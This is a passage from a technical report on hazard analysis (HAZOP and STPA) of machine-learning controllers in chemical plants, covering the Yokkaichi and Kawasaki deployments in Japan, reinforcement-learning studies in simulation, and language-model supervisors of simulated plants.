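In the engineering review that followed, the companies ran the controller on past data to check whether it was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and also checked whether the product stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team retrained it, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The check on past problems is the closest the companies' published accounts come to a HAZOP question. But past data include only problems the column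 had during that period, and a HAZOP team also asks about failures that have never happened.

For the next six months, operators read the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. This partly made up for the weakness of the test on past data, because the real column was now responding to the controller's own settings. Settings that operators rejected never reached the column, though, and in closed-loop mode the controller would apply such settings unless a limit or an interlock blocked them. The number of rejected recommendations and the reasons for rejecting them would be valuable evidence about the closed-loop system, but Control Global gives neither.

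In the closed-loop version, the controller sends valve openings to the plant through the DCS. JSR evaluated the controller's safety and determined what protection it would need, while Yokogawa built and maintained it. The table compares the closed-loop version, as the companies and the ministry describe it, with the version in the published assessment.

| | Assessed in March 2021 | In operation from January 2022 |
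|---|---|---|
| Who sets the valves | Operator, after judging the suggestion | Controller, through the DCS |
| Limit on output | Range corresponding to the safe specifications | Rule-based limits |
| Check on each setting | Operator's experience | None by a person beforehand; operators can watch a predicted level on a display |
| Detection of AI faults | Not described | A mechanism that detects malfunction or failure to act |
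| Independent protection | Interlocks and alarms, as generic examples | Existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown |
| If the AI performs badly | Operator ignores it | Operator stops it and returns to conventional operation |

The existing interlocks and shutdown systems are the strongest part of this arrangement. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a conference in 2026 that the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

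The display is a weaker safeguard. A second learned model predicts the liquid level from 16 plant variables, and operators can use the prediction to judge whether the controller's valve movements are appropriate, according to the ministry's 2022 collection. This should help, since comparing a predicted level with the target is much easier than judging a valve movement alone. However, Yokogawa used the same design documents for this model and for the simulator used to train the controller, so an error in the documents could cause errors in both. The Liaison Council also does not accept two learned systems as backups for each other.

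The mechanism for detecting malfunctions should detect a program that has stopped. The collection does not specify what the mechanism tests for, so it is unclear whether it would also detect a program that is running normally but making bad choices.

A CHAZOP team would ask where the valves end up when the AI fails or its link to the DCS drops. The companies planned a response to AI malfunctions but have not described it in their releases. Holding the valves in their last positions may be acceptable here, although it was the wrong response in the English reactor. Under the old routine, operators left the valves alone for up to 15 minutes between checks, which suggests that the column can usually tolerate fixed valves for about that long. The team would still want to know how long the column could tolerate them in a snowstorm, or just after the controller had made a large move.

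A member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that if things went wrong, they could stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, normal operation had meant manual adjustment, because neither the DCS nor APC could control them. The fallback therefore depends on operators staying skilled at a task they no longer perform. After four years, some operators on shift may have little experience of it.

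Kansai Electric Power described a similar concern about its power stations in the ministry's 2021 collection. It still relied on veterans' know-how to handle accidents, and feared that skills would decline as automation spread. It responded by adding notes to its manuals on the finer points of each job as well as the steps. The accounts of Yokkaichi mention no similar measure and no regular practice at running the column by hand.

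### Operators who asked to stop the AI

Operators could stop the controller at any time, but a member of the production team told Yokogawa about several calls during the first 35 days from operators asking if it was OK to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. According to Sakura's later account, the controller ran for the whole period without a manual takeover, so none of the calls can have led to one.

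The calls matter for the hazard analysis because the operator's ability to stop the AI is one of the listed safeguards. The operators could see that a valve had moved unexpectedly, but they apparently could not tell whether the move was good or mistaken. In STPA, "operator does not stop the AI when the level is heading out of range" is an unsafe control action. Its plausible causes include uncertainty about the valve move and the delay while an operator finds a manager and explains the situation. Fifteen minutes may be enough time for that call, but an analyst should check this against the column's fastest possible disturbance and make sure operators know they may stop the AI without asking.

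The staff also said that operators had since become comfortable with the controller and had picked up new ideas from watching it. One put the current model's reliability at 100%. Greater trust makes needless stops less likely, but it probably also makes operators slower to act on the rare occasion when they should. Leveson and Stephanopoulos advise that supervisors need a mental model of the controller, but people who watch it run well for months learn what it normally does and much less about how it behaves when it is wrong.

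### The operating record

The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. JSR and Yokogawa reported that the product met its specifications and went to customers, and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Yokogawa said that, based on its own survey, this was the first time an AI had directly set the valves or other outputs of a chemical plant. The run took place in winter, so it did not test the AI in summer conditions.

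The trial resumed after the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. By March 2023, when ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller, it had run for almost a year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa reported no problems and 40% less steam than under manual control. That figure is relative to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. At the 2026 conference, Sakura said that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

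The companies' accounts conflict over which model was running after the first shutdown. According to Yokogawa's website, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after engineers had studied the controller's behaviour and data from the plant. According to the 2023 release, the same model stayed in use even though the plant had been modified during a routine shutdown, which Matsubara took as a sign of robustness. The two passages may refer to different shutdowns, or "the same model" may mean the same design with small adjustments.

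The difference matters to a hazard analyst. If the engineers replaced the model in April, the 35-day run tested a different controller from the one that ran for the following year. If they kept it, the controller was operating a plant that had changed since its training. Either change called for a new hazard review, but the accounts mention none. At the time of the interview, the staff were also building another model, and expected to switch back to the current one if the new one did not work. That option is useful, but somebody has to notice that the new model is worse before it does harm.

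All of these results come from the two companies. The press releases are joint statements, and the account on Yokogawa's website is promotional. Control Global's article, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports Sakura's talk at Yokogawa's user conference. The ministry's collections describe a project that the ministry had subsidised, and the companies evidently supplied the details. Yokogawa also had a product to sell, having launched a service based on this kind of AI a month before it announced the formal adoption.

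The central claim is still credible, because ENEOS Materials would have little reason to keep a controller for four years if it repeatedly spoiled the product. The claim of no model-related problems is harder to assess, since the companies decide what counts as one. They have not reported how often the controller's output reached its rule-based limits, how often an interlock acted, or how often operators stopped the AI after the first 35 days. Those counts would show how much the column has depended on the surrounding protection, because a column can produce good butadiene for years even if its interlocks act more often than they used to.

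The current model keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like to reduce that to about 2%. They also hope to use the same kind of controller in the downstream polymerisation plant, where butadiene becomes rubber, but expect that to be difficult. Using it there would require a new hazard analysis, because polymerisation can run away if there is too little cooling. A badly timed valve movement could do much more damage there than in the distillation column, and the operators might have far less than 15 minutes to correct it.

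## The butadiene and crude oil units at Kawasaki

ENEOS, the oil company that bought the Yokkaichi plant in 2022, also runs two learned controllers at its Kawasaki refinery. It built them with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. One has operated a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, and the other has operated a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024. The two companies' assessment under the Japanese guidelines dates from March 2021 and, unlike the one for Yokkaichi, covers closed-loop mode.

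### Forecasts that move valves

The Kawasaki system uses supervised regression, unlike the Yokkaichi controller, which learned by trial and error. In supervised regression, developers give a model past measurements and the outcomes that followed, then adjust it until its forecasts match those outcomes. According to the Liaison Council's summary of the assessment, the inputs are recent histories of flow, temperature, pressure, liquid level and fluid properties. The model forecasts quantities such as product properties and flow rates. The developers supplemented the plant's data with simulated data, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021).

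A chart in that release shows the system predicting that one product property would rise past its upper limit if nobody touched the valves. The system therefore moved a valve early, and the property stayed within its limits.

In a plan presented to a public-private council on plant safety, ENEOS (2020) distinguished stabilising control from optimising control. Stabilising control keeps the plant within its upper and lower limits when something disturbs it, and optimising control keeps moving the plant towards its most profitable point. When a disturbance is pushing the plant towards a limit, the danger may be that the system fails to give a command. Optimising commands are optional because the plant is already running acceptably, so the main danger is that the system gives one it should not.

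### What the companies required

The assessment is example 5-1 in the Council's summary. It sets four requirements:

| Type | What the whole system should achieve | What the learned component must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | Never operate equipment beyond its design limits | Keep its output within a range that is safe for operation |
| Risk avoidance | Indicate whether present conditions are inside or outside the trained range | Rarely judge conditions to be inside the range when they are outside |
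| Performance | Give operators as few alarms to respond to as possible | Bring DCS alarms caused by disturbances close to zero |
| Performance | Balance production and energy use in steady conditions | Keep an indicator of both, expressed in money, above a set level |

The system sends its settings directly to the plant, so it falls in the strictest column of the AISL table. The summary gives no AISL or target error rates. Those belong in the full record, which the Council published separately. Interlocks and safety valves remain in place, and someone still monitors the plant's condition.

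The first requirement resembles the output limit at Yokkaichi and has the same weakness, because settings that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Dangerous combinations are harder to check for when there are more valves. Rodríguez and Díaz's STPA table for a reactor with five control valves had 243 rows, one for each combination of three states per valve. A similar table would need 19,683 rows for the nine valves that the Kawasaki butadiene system moves, and about 1.6 million for the crude oil system's thirteen. Nobody could review such a table by hand, so analysts would have to group the valves or search the combinations by computer.

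The companies also argued that the system would make the plant safer. Fires and leaks at Japan's hazardous facilities were not declining, and automation would remove some operating mistakes and free people to look for faulty equipment. The summary also lists the ability to run the plant with fewer people, for example during an epidemic. Both benefits are plausible, but a plant run with fewer people has fewer available to look for faulty equipment. The second requirement also depends on staff, because a warning about unfamiliar conditions is of little use unless someone is there to act on it.

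### Mistaking an unfamiliar state for a familiar one

The model still produces a forecast outside its trained range, but an operator can't tell from the number alone that it is close to a guess. In closed-loop mode, the system would move the valves based on that forecast. The companies guard against this with the second requirement, which has no equivalent in example 5-2, the Yokkaichi assessment.

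The check can give a needless warning by classifying a familiar state as unfamiliar, or it can miss an unfamiliar state and let an unreliable forecast go on controlling the plant without anyone knowing. The companies set a requirement only for the second error. That is the right priority, but a system could meet the requirement by warning all the time. A check that runs once a minute and gives a false warning 1% of the time would produce about 14 false warnings a day, and operators would soon ignore them.

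The limits of the trained range are also difficult to define. The simplest check compares each measurement with the highest and lowest values in the training data, but it can miss unfamiliar combinations. For example, a column may have run with high feed and strong heating, and with low feed and weak heating, but never with high feed and weak heating. That new combination would pass the check because each measurement is within its own range. A better check compares combinations of measurements, but someone still has to decide how far from the data a combination may be before it counts as unfamiliar.

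As worded in the summary, the requirement concerns the plant's present condition. But a proposed valve movement can be unfamiliar even when the condition is familiar. For example, if operators have met a certain temperature hundreds of times and always made small adjustments, the data contain no large adjustment at that temperature. The output limit would stop a large adjustment only if it fell outside the fixed range. A thorough check would therefore test the proposed movement as well as the plant's condition.

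Measuring the error rate is harder still, because unfamiliar states are rare. If the plant spends one hour in a thousand in such states, a useless check that labels every state "familiar" is wrong only 0.1% of the time. The meaningful figure is the share of unfamiliar states that the check misses, and estimating it takes many unfamiliar states. To show with 95% confidence that the check misses fewer than one in ten, the developers would need 29 separate episodes without a miss. For fewer than one in a hundred, they would need 299. At three episodes a year, a plant would take about ten years to reach 29 and a century to reach 299. Recording data more often does not help, because all the readings from one upset count as a single episode.

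Other companies also had too little data on abnormal operation. Nippon Steel said in the industry ministry's 2021 collection that it had tried to detect abnormalities in steelmaking from large data sets, with limited success because it had so few abnormal cases. The Liaison Council acknowledges the problem in its guidelines for a related application, early warning of abnormalities, which require thorough sampling of normal operation but not training data for every kind of abnormality.

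Developers can create test cases by simulating unusual conditions, as one entry in the ministry's collection recommends, although a simulator's results are least certain where there are no plant data to compare them with. They can also leave part of the real data out of training, such as one summer or one type of feed, and see whether the check flags it as unfamiliar. This method uses real measurements and is easy to repeat, but it covers only the kinds of novelty that developers thought to leave out. A HAZOP could help by supplying other deviations to try.

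The summary requires the system to indicate an "unknown field" but does not specify whether it then freezes the valves, returns them to conventional control or continues until an operator steps in. The project appealed to ENEOS partly because AI might adjust more valves at once than a person can. An operator who takes over after a warning would therefore face a task that the company considers beyond human ability, and would do so in unusual conditions. A hazard analysis of the takeover would need to establish which valves conventional control can handle and how long the rest can stay where they are.

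### From a two-day run to continuous operation

The first closed-loop run the companies announced lasted two days, on the butadiene extraction unit. ENEOS said in December 2021 that, according to its own research, no AI had run a petrochemical plant in Japan before. In the Japanese release (ENEOS, 2021), it added that the system kept the unit steady through disturbances such as changes in the amount of feed. More tests followed, and continuous operation began in January 2023.

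| | Butadiene unit, two-day run in 2021 | Butadiene unit, from January 2023 | Crude oil unit, from January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Not given | 363 | 930 |
| Key factors monitored | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Valves adjusted | 12 | 9 | 13 |

The figures for continuous operation come from two Preferred Networks publications, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) and *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024).

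The system that went into continuous use on the butadiene unit had about half as many key factors as the one in the two-day run, and three fewer valves. The companies do not explain the difference. They may have found that some valves were better left to conventional control, or counted differently. If they did reduce the system's scope, the hazard analysis needed revising, because another controller would have operated the valves it dropped, and two controllers on one unit can work against each other.

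According to the ministry's collection, ENEOS planned to change the model often, alternating between developing it and trying it in the plant, which it could do because it owned the plant. This is a good way to find out where a model fails, but it also means the plant runs under a series of different controllers. The output limits and interlocks should hold for all of them, but evidence about the forecasts and the trained-range check applies only to the version that produced it.

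The companies report that both systems ran their units more efficiently than people did. They support this with charts of a product property staying close to its target and, for the crude oil unit, a chart of the system handling a change of crude. The releases contain no figures for energy, yield or alarms, although two of the four requirements in the assessment concern these. They also do not report how often the system warned of unfamiliar conditions, how often operators took over or how often an interlock acted. The record is less detailed than the one for Yokkaichi, where the companies published a steam saving and described the operators' calls.

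In a progress report to the same public-private council on 28 February 2024, ENEOS (2024) said the AI on the butadiene unit was in constant use. The report did not mention the crude oil unit, where the companies later said the AI had started in January. ENEOS also asked the government to consider long-term subsidies, because it expected difficult AI projects such as autonomous plant operation to take years. An undated page on the company's website, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists both units as in regular operation.

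Neither company appears to have published new operating figures for Kawasaki in 2025 or 2026. In June 2026, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026) announced an alliance with Preferred Networks to develop AI for autonomous machinery, mainly in infrastructure and national security.

### A feed that changes with each crude

An atmospheric distillation unit separates crude oil into products such as gasoline, kerosene and heavy oil. Crudes from different fields contain these in different proportions, so each change of crude moves the whole unit to a new state. In the Liaison Council's example refinery, the crude changes roughly every three days.

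No separate safety assessment of the crude oil unit seems to have been published. The companies may regard the four requirements as covering both units, since Example 5-1 names no particular unit and ENEOS wanted a general-purpose AI for typical refinery and petrochemical equipment. The same requirements could apply to both, but the AISL would need to be assessed for each unit because it depends on the harm a bad command could do there and on the protection installed.

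The example also fits the crude oil unit less well. Its disturbances are outdoor temperature and weather, and it optimises production and energy only in steady conditions. The Council classifies changing crude as unsteady operation, and the 2024 release presents it as one of the main things the system handles.

The Council advises keeping raw materials within the expected range and gives crude type as its example. A new crude could easily lead to the error in the second requirement. If the instruments do not measure the feed's composition directly, temperatures and flows may look ordinary for some time after an unfamiliar crude arrives. Refinery staff normally know which crude is coming next, so they could check it against a list of the crudes in the training data before the change begins, and keep the unit under conventional control if it is not listed.

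The list should include changes from one crude to another as well as the crudes themselves, because the unit contains a mixture of the old and new crudes for several hours during a change. A refinery that uses 20 crudes has 380 possible changes. At one change every three days, going through them all once would take more than three years. In practice it would take much longer, because some changes are common and others rare. A model can probably generalize to many of the missing changes from similar ones. The developers could test this by leaving some changes out of the training data and comparing the model's forecasts for them with what happened.

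### What an analyst can inspect

A forecast is easier to check than a valve setting. If the Kawasaki model predicts a temperature an hour ahead, an analyst can compare the prediction with the measured temperature an hour later, then sort the errors by season, crude or feed rate to see where the model is weak. This method doesn't work for the valve openings chosen by the trial-and-error controller at Yokkaichi.

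Advisory systems can be just as opaque. An anonymised case in the University of Tokyo's *AI Guidance in Plant Operation* (2022) describes a system, trained by deep reinforcement learning, that shows operators the next ideal setting for their manual controllers but gives no evidence for it. A system of the Kawasaki type could show its forecast beside each movement, so operators could see what the movement was meant to prevent.

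Forecasts also help with the last step of STPA, because the analyst can ask whether an unsafe command came from a wrong forecast or from a bad response to a correct one. The published accounts describe the forecasting much better than the choice of response. The Council's summary does not explain how the system turns forecasts into valve openings, and the 2021 release suggests that the system may also have learned part of that choice from data.

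A model can forecast past operation accurately and still be wrong about what the valves do. Suppose operators always opened a cooling valve when the temperature was rising. The data would show the valve opening as the temperature rose, and a model could learn that opening the valve makes the unit hotter. Its forecasts would be accurate while operators ran the unit, but would fail once the model began controlling the valve. Simulated data can correct this, because a simulator can open the valve when the temperature is steady. The Council does not rule out models that rely on correlations with no known engineering cause, at least for detecting abnormalities, provided that the user and vendor have agreed and safety is ensured. For a system that moves valves, an analyst should insist on tests in which each valve moves independently, first in the simulator and then, in small steps, on the plant.

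ENEOS also planned to use differences between forecasts and measurements as early signs of equipment faults. These differences could also reveal an unfamiliar state that the trained-range check had missed, but only after the forecast had gone wrong and the system might already have acted on it. They would not identify the cause of a growing error, which might be a fouled heat exchanger, a drifting sensor or a crude that was not in the model's training data, and each of these needs a different response.

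## Reinforcement-learning controllers analysed in simulation

The companies at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki had little data on how their controllers would behave in rare conditions. In a simulator, researchers can repeatedly stop the cooling or jam a valve without hurting anyone. Academic researchers already train most of their learned controllers for chemical processes in simulation. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) gives safety as the reason, and notes that a controller's quality depends heavily on how accurate the simulation is.

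Research on these controllers commonly uses three simulated plants: a stirred-tank reactor, a distillation column, and the Tennessee Eastman process, which models a whole plant and is based on a real one. Published HAZOP or STPA studies of a learned controller on any of them are hard to find, and there may be none. Researchers have set limits for such controllers and tested them against faults, but without systematically searching for what could go wrong. Others have combined STPA with reinforcement learning in two methods, STPA-RL and RL-STPA, which they tried on a railway platform door and a drone.

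### Safety as a set of limits

A stirred-tank reactor is a mixed vessel with a feed, an outlet and usually a jacket that heats or cools it. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) tests a controller on a simulated reactor of this kind. The controller observes two concentrations and two temperatures, and sets the feed and the heat flow. The researchers limited the concentrations and the reactor temperature because crossing those limits could make the tank fail or explode. They also tested their method with an inaccurate model of the reactor, whose parameters differed from those of the simulated one.

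*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) deals with a controller that sets the coolant temperature for a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. The method relies on a control invariant set, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the reactor inside the set. Outside it, recovery may be impossible. For example, below a certain concentration of reactant, the reactor becomes unstable whatever the coolant temperature. A supervisor corrects unsafe actions before they reach the reactor. The method thus defines precisely when a control action comes too late, which STPA leaves to the chemists to determine. But this definition assumes that the coolant reaches the temperature the controller sets, so it no longer holds if the coolant valve sticks.

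*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) used two standard learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, and tried 96 combinations of training settings in each of three scenarios. Among controllers that acted on the process directly, it selected the best by percentage of constraint violations. Controllers that adjusted an operating recipe did better than the direct controllers. A recipe would also help a HAZOP team, because people can read it.

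All three studies tested controllers against limits chosen in advance. A HAZOP team would ask what could push the process past those limits, including causes missing from the simulator's equations, such as a blocked line, and what would happen next. A controller that breaks a temperature limit 1% of the time might exceed it by only half a degree, or it might cause the relief valve to open.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) instead starts from named hazardous events in a simulated formaldehyde plant, such as the depressurisation of a methanol tank. It tests whether a learned system's recommended settings help an operator during these events. An STPA of the same system would also examine which recommendations could cause such an event.

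### Language models as plant supervisors

In 2026, several researchers used large language models to supervise the ordinary control loops of simulated chemical plants. The models were trained on text, not on the plant, and did not move valves directly. They are a different kind of learned controller from the ones in Japan, but the researchers described the models' failures in enough detail to compare them with STPA's unsafe control actions.

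Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, used the Tennessee Eastman process. It trips if the reactor gets too hot, its pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, or a vessel becomes too full or too empty. A model could change target values within limits, switch on ready-made protective loops, or shut the plant down. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. Under ordinary control alone, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. Under four versions of the supervisor, it tripped in 3 of 156:

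- One model mistook an imbalance in the feed for a sticking valve and did not switch on the loops that would have corrected it. The stripper, one of the plant's vessels, overfilled.
- Another model intervened in a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and the stripper drained.
- The same model diagnosed a different disturbance correctly and took the right action, then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. Its corrections overfilled the stripper.

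In STPA terms, the first failure is a missing command, and the other two are commands that should not have been given. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention, and did no harm in 41 of those 42. An STPA analyst would still list these unnecessary commands, because whether a command does harm depends on the state of the plant at the time.

Software checked each proposed command, partly by simulating its effect. It did not prevent the second and third trips because each resulted from a series of commands that were individually acceptable. When Alhazmi removed all the checks for the main model, the model still kept the plant running in all 39 runs, so these scenarios hardly tested the checks.

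Alhazmi added no artificial sensor or actuator faults, though a HAZOP team would certainly consider such faults. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) added them to a simulated reactor and distillation column that make acetone, and tested four language models on the resulting scenarios. Without the models, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checks on the models' actions, three of the four models reduced that number to between five and eight.

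One of the simulated faults makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. A controller that tries to hold the reading at its normal 3.0 bar will push the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, past the first high-pressure trip at 4.0 bar. Any controller, learned or not, would do this while working exactly as specified. The simulated interlocks use the true pressure, so the sensor fault does not affect them. In a real plant, the owner would have to fit separate sensors for the interlocks to get the same protection.

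In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could prevent a stop. A better model would not help in these scenarios unless it could take other actions. Their tests also leave out one of STPA's four kinds of unsafe action, because the simulated clock stops while a model decides, so a slow decision never makes a command late. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the benchmark's interlocks without a formal HAZOP.

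A check on commands can itself be faulty. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) simulated each of a model's proposals 30 minutes ahead and blocked any that would break one of nine limits. In one set of tests, 534 of the check's 590 interventions occurred because the column's target purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so the check treated ordinary operation as a violation. A HAZOP of the check might have caught this, because applying the guide word "more" to a target already on its limit immediately gives a violation.

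### HILLS and DeepSTPA

Tests like these show how a controller fails, but the cause may lie in its training data or reward. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method, HILLS, for finding such causes. HILLS applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the development of the machine-learning component, and the inside of the model.

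At the second level, the guide words take on new meanings. "Less" means a smaller amount of data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. A problem at this level cannot hurt anyone directly, so analysts using HILLS class it as a "latent hazard" and trace it up to the whole system. In the published example, wrong labels on training images make an underwater vehicle worse at recognising objects as it looks for its dock. The example covers only the vehicle's vision, not its motion planning, which uses reinforcement learning.

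The guide words would suit a process controller well. Applying "less" to the training data might lead a team to notice that few batches had late cooling. Applying "part of" to the reward might reveal that it includes steam but not the liquid level.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Most were about cars, ships, robots or drones, and none was about a process plant. This may be partly because the search terms included robotics and autonomous systems but not process control.

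The survey found that most papers analysed only the finished system in operation, with just two of the 31 also covering its development, and that all of them treated the learned component as a single unit. To address these gaps, Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model, and also divides the model into its layers. They compared it with ordinary STPA on a car's automatic emergency braking system.

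The added control loops would be valuable in a plant because they would show who sets the reward, who approves the simulator, and what information from the plant reaches those people. An analyst could then list "developer retrains the controller without updating the simulator after a plant modification" as an unsafe control action. That entry would have been sensible at Yokkaichi, where staff modified the plant during a shutdown.

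Dividing the model into layers seems less useful. In an image-recognition network, some layers extract features and others classify them, so an analyst can ask how each function might fail. The networks in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* had only two or three layers of 10 to 50 units, and layers like that rarely have separate functions that an analyst could name.

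### STPA-RL: learning as the analyst's tool

Chang, Kwon and Kwon's *STPA-RL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to help with the last step of STPA, the search for causes. The learning agent is an analysis tool, and the system under study need not contain any machine learning. The researchers tried the method on a platform screen door, which separates a railway platform from the track.

They turn the results of the first three STPA steps into a Markov decision process. This is a model in which the current state and the chosen action determine how likely each next state is. The procedure runs as follows:

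1. Analysts identify the hazards, draw the control structure and list the unsafe control actions by hand. For the door, they found 4 hazards and 11 unsafe control actions.
2. The variables in the controller's process model become the states. The door has four positions, the train can be stopped, ready or moving, and an obstacle is either present or absent, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states.
3. The commands become the actions. The door has two, open and close, so there are 48 pairs of state and action.
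4. The unsafe control actions become penalties. A safe command earns a point, while an unsafe one brings a negative reward and leads to a hazard.
5. Programmers write rules for what follows each command. The door moves one stage at a time, for example from closed to opening, and obstacles appear at random.
6. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.
7. The researchers run the trained agent for another 1,000 episodes and record its path. Whenever it reaches a hazard, the last safe step and the unsafe step after it form a loss scenario.

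The analysis produced 38 loss scenarios. In one, the agent correctly commands the door to keep opening after the train has stopped, but commands "open" again when the door is fully open and the train is ready to leave. The most frequent hazard was the door failing to close before departure, with 38% of the total, although closing on a person or object accounted for more of the possible hazardous states. Chang and colleagues recommend using such frequencies to decide which hazards to deal with first.

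That recommendation is doubtful, because the frequencies come from the remaining mistakes of an agent that chooses its commands partly at random. A real door controller with written rules would make different mistakes, or the same ones at different rates. The paths are more useful than the frequencies, because an analyst can check whether the real controller could follow them.

The door example also shows how an error in the reward can hide a hazard. The agent gets its point for opening the door whenever the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the train is moving. One published scenario starts with a closed door opening on a moving train, and this step is counted as safe, although the researchers' first safety constraint requires the door to stay closed while the train moves. The search will not identify a hazard that the reward treats as correct behaviour, so someone has to check the reward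 against the constraints before the search begins.

With only 48 pairs, a person could also have checked the door by hand. The case for STPA-RL depends on larger systems, which Chang and colleagues leave to future work. For the two-valve reactor, the translation might look like this:

| STPA result | Decision process | Platform door | Two-valve reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process model | States | Door position, train motion, obstacle | Positions of both valves, cooling flow, temperature, time since the catalyst valve opened |
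| Commands | Actions | Open or close the door | Open or close either valve |
| Unsafe control actions | Penalties | Opening the door while the train moves | Opening the water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve |
| Behaviour of the process | Rules for the next state | Door moves one stage per command | Simulator of heat and pressure |

The search could find many sequences that end with too little cooling, but it would not find Kletz's accident, because the table has no gearbox signal and no rule that freezes the outputs. An analyst could add both, but would first have to think of them, which is the hardest part.

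### RL-STPA: testing the trained controller

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analyse the trained controller itself. They argue that ordinary STPA works poorly for a single network that maps sensor readings directly to actions. They keep STPA's first step but divide the task into phases instead of modelling the control structure.

The analysts use the example of a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The mission's phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The drone trains on the whole mission at once, over 20 million time steps, so that it can learn strategies that span several phases. The analysts then test each phase separately.

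They fill in the usual STPA table for each phase, but with a whole behaviour in place of a command. For obstacle avoidance, the drone might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late, or react too weakly. To find out when these happen, they add disturbances to the simulation:

- Sensors: random noise, up to half the field of view blocked, and delays of up to five frames.
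- Actuators: random noise and delays of up to five time steps.
- Surroundings: wind of up to 40 miles per hour, fog and moving obstacles.

The published tests cover obstacle avoidance. The drone succeeded in every flight past a single tree, both in calm air and in a wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance of the wrong strength. They conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided that the obstacles do not vary in size.

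The evidence does not support that conclusion. Even in calm air with one tree, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the analysts listed as a hazard. The tests were also small. If the researchers flew 20 times at each wind speed, as the round percentages suggest, then a 95% success rate means one failure, and the true failure rate could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence).

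Test coverage is another weak point. The method calls for a grid of disturbances, with more tests in the regions that matter most. A full grid of eight kinds of disturbance at five levels each has 390,625 combinations, which would require nearly 8 million flights at 20 per combination. The drone results cover five wind speeds and one change of obstacle. The researchers promise numerical measures of coverage but give no figure for the drone. Two simple measures would be the share of combinations tested and the share of unsafe control actions that at least one test could have revealed.

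The last step uses the identified hazards to change the training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million time steps each, with increasing wind, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They then repeat the analysis on the retrained drone until it meets the safety requirements. They have not published results for the retrained drone, so it is not yet clear whether this loop works. In slides from the year before, titled *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn (2025) placed RL-STPA within a seven-stage process that runs from requirements to use in service, and noted that use will generate new requirements.

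Ordinary STPA can still handle some learned controllers. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies it to a research-stage insulin-dosing controller trained by reinforcement learning. Such a controller is closer to a process plant than a drone is, because it adjusts a flow in response to a measurement. Three analysts, two of them experts in reinforcement learning, met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to complete this analysis and one other. They did not consider how people would use the controller in practice.

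### RL-STPA in a process plant

Nobody seems to have tried RL-STPA on a process plant. The table shows what might change if someone did. Most of its fault sizes come from Vyas and Mercangöz.

| | Drone | Process plant |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | Take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, landing | Start-up, steady running, change of feed, recovery from a disturbance, shutdown |
| Sensor faults | Noise, blocked view, delay | Pressure reads 1.2 bar low; level reading freezes |
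| Actuator faults | Noise, delay | Valve passes 20% of its design flow; heater sticks at full output; pump stops |
| Surroundings | Wind, fog, moving obstacles | Cooling water 3°C warmer; condenser at 20% of its effectiveness; unfamiliar feed |
| Sign of danger | Less than 0.25 metres from an obstacle | Process passes a limit, or an interlock acts |
| Length of one test | One flight past an obstacle | Hours or days |

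A batch reactor's operation is easy to divide into phases because its recipe is already divided into them. A distillation column may run steadily for months, so the analysts would do better to define its phases by type of disturbance than by time. A HAZOP worksheet for the column would give them a list of disturbances.

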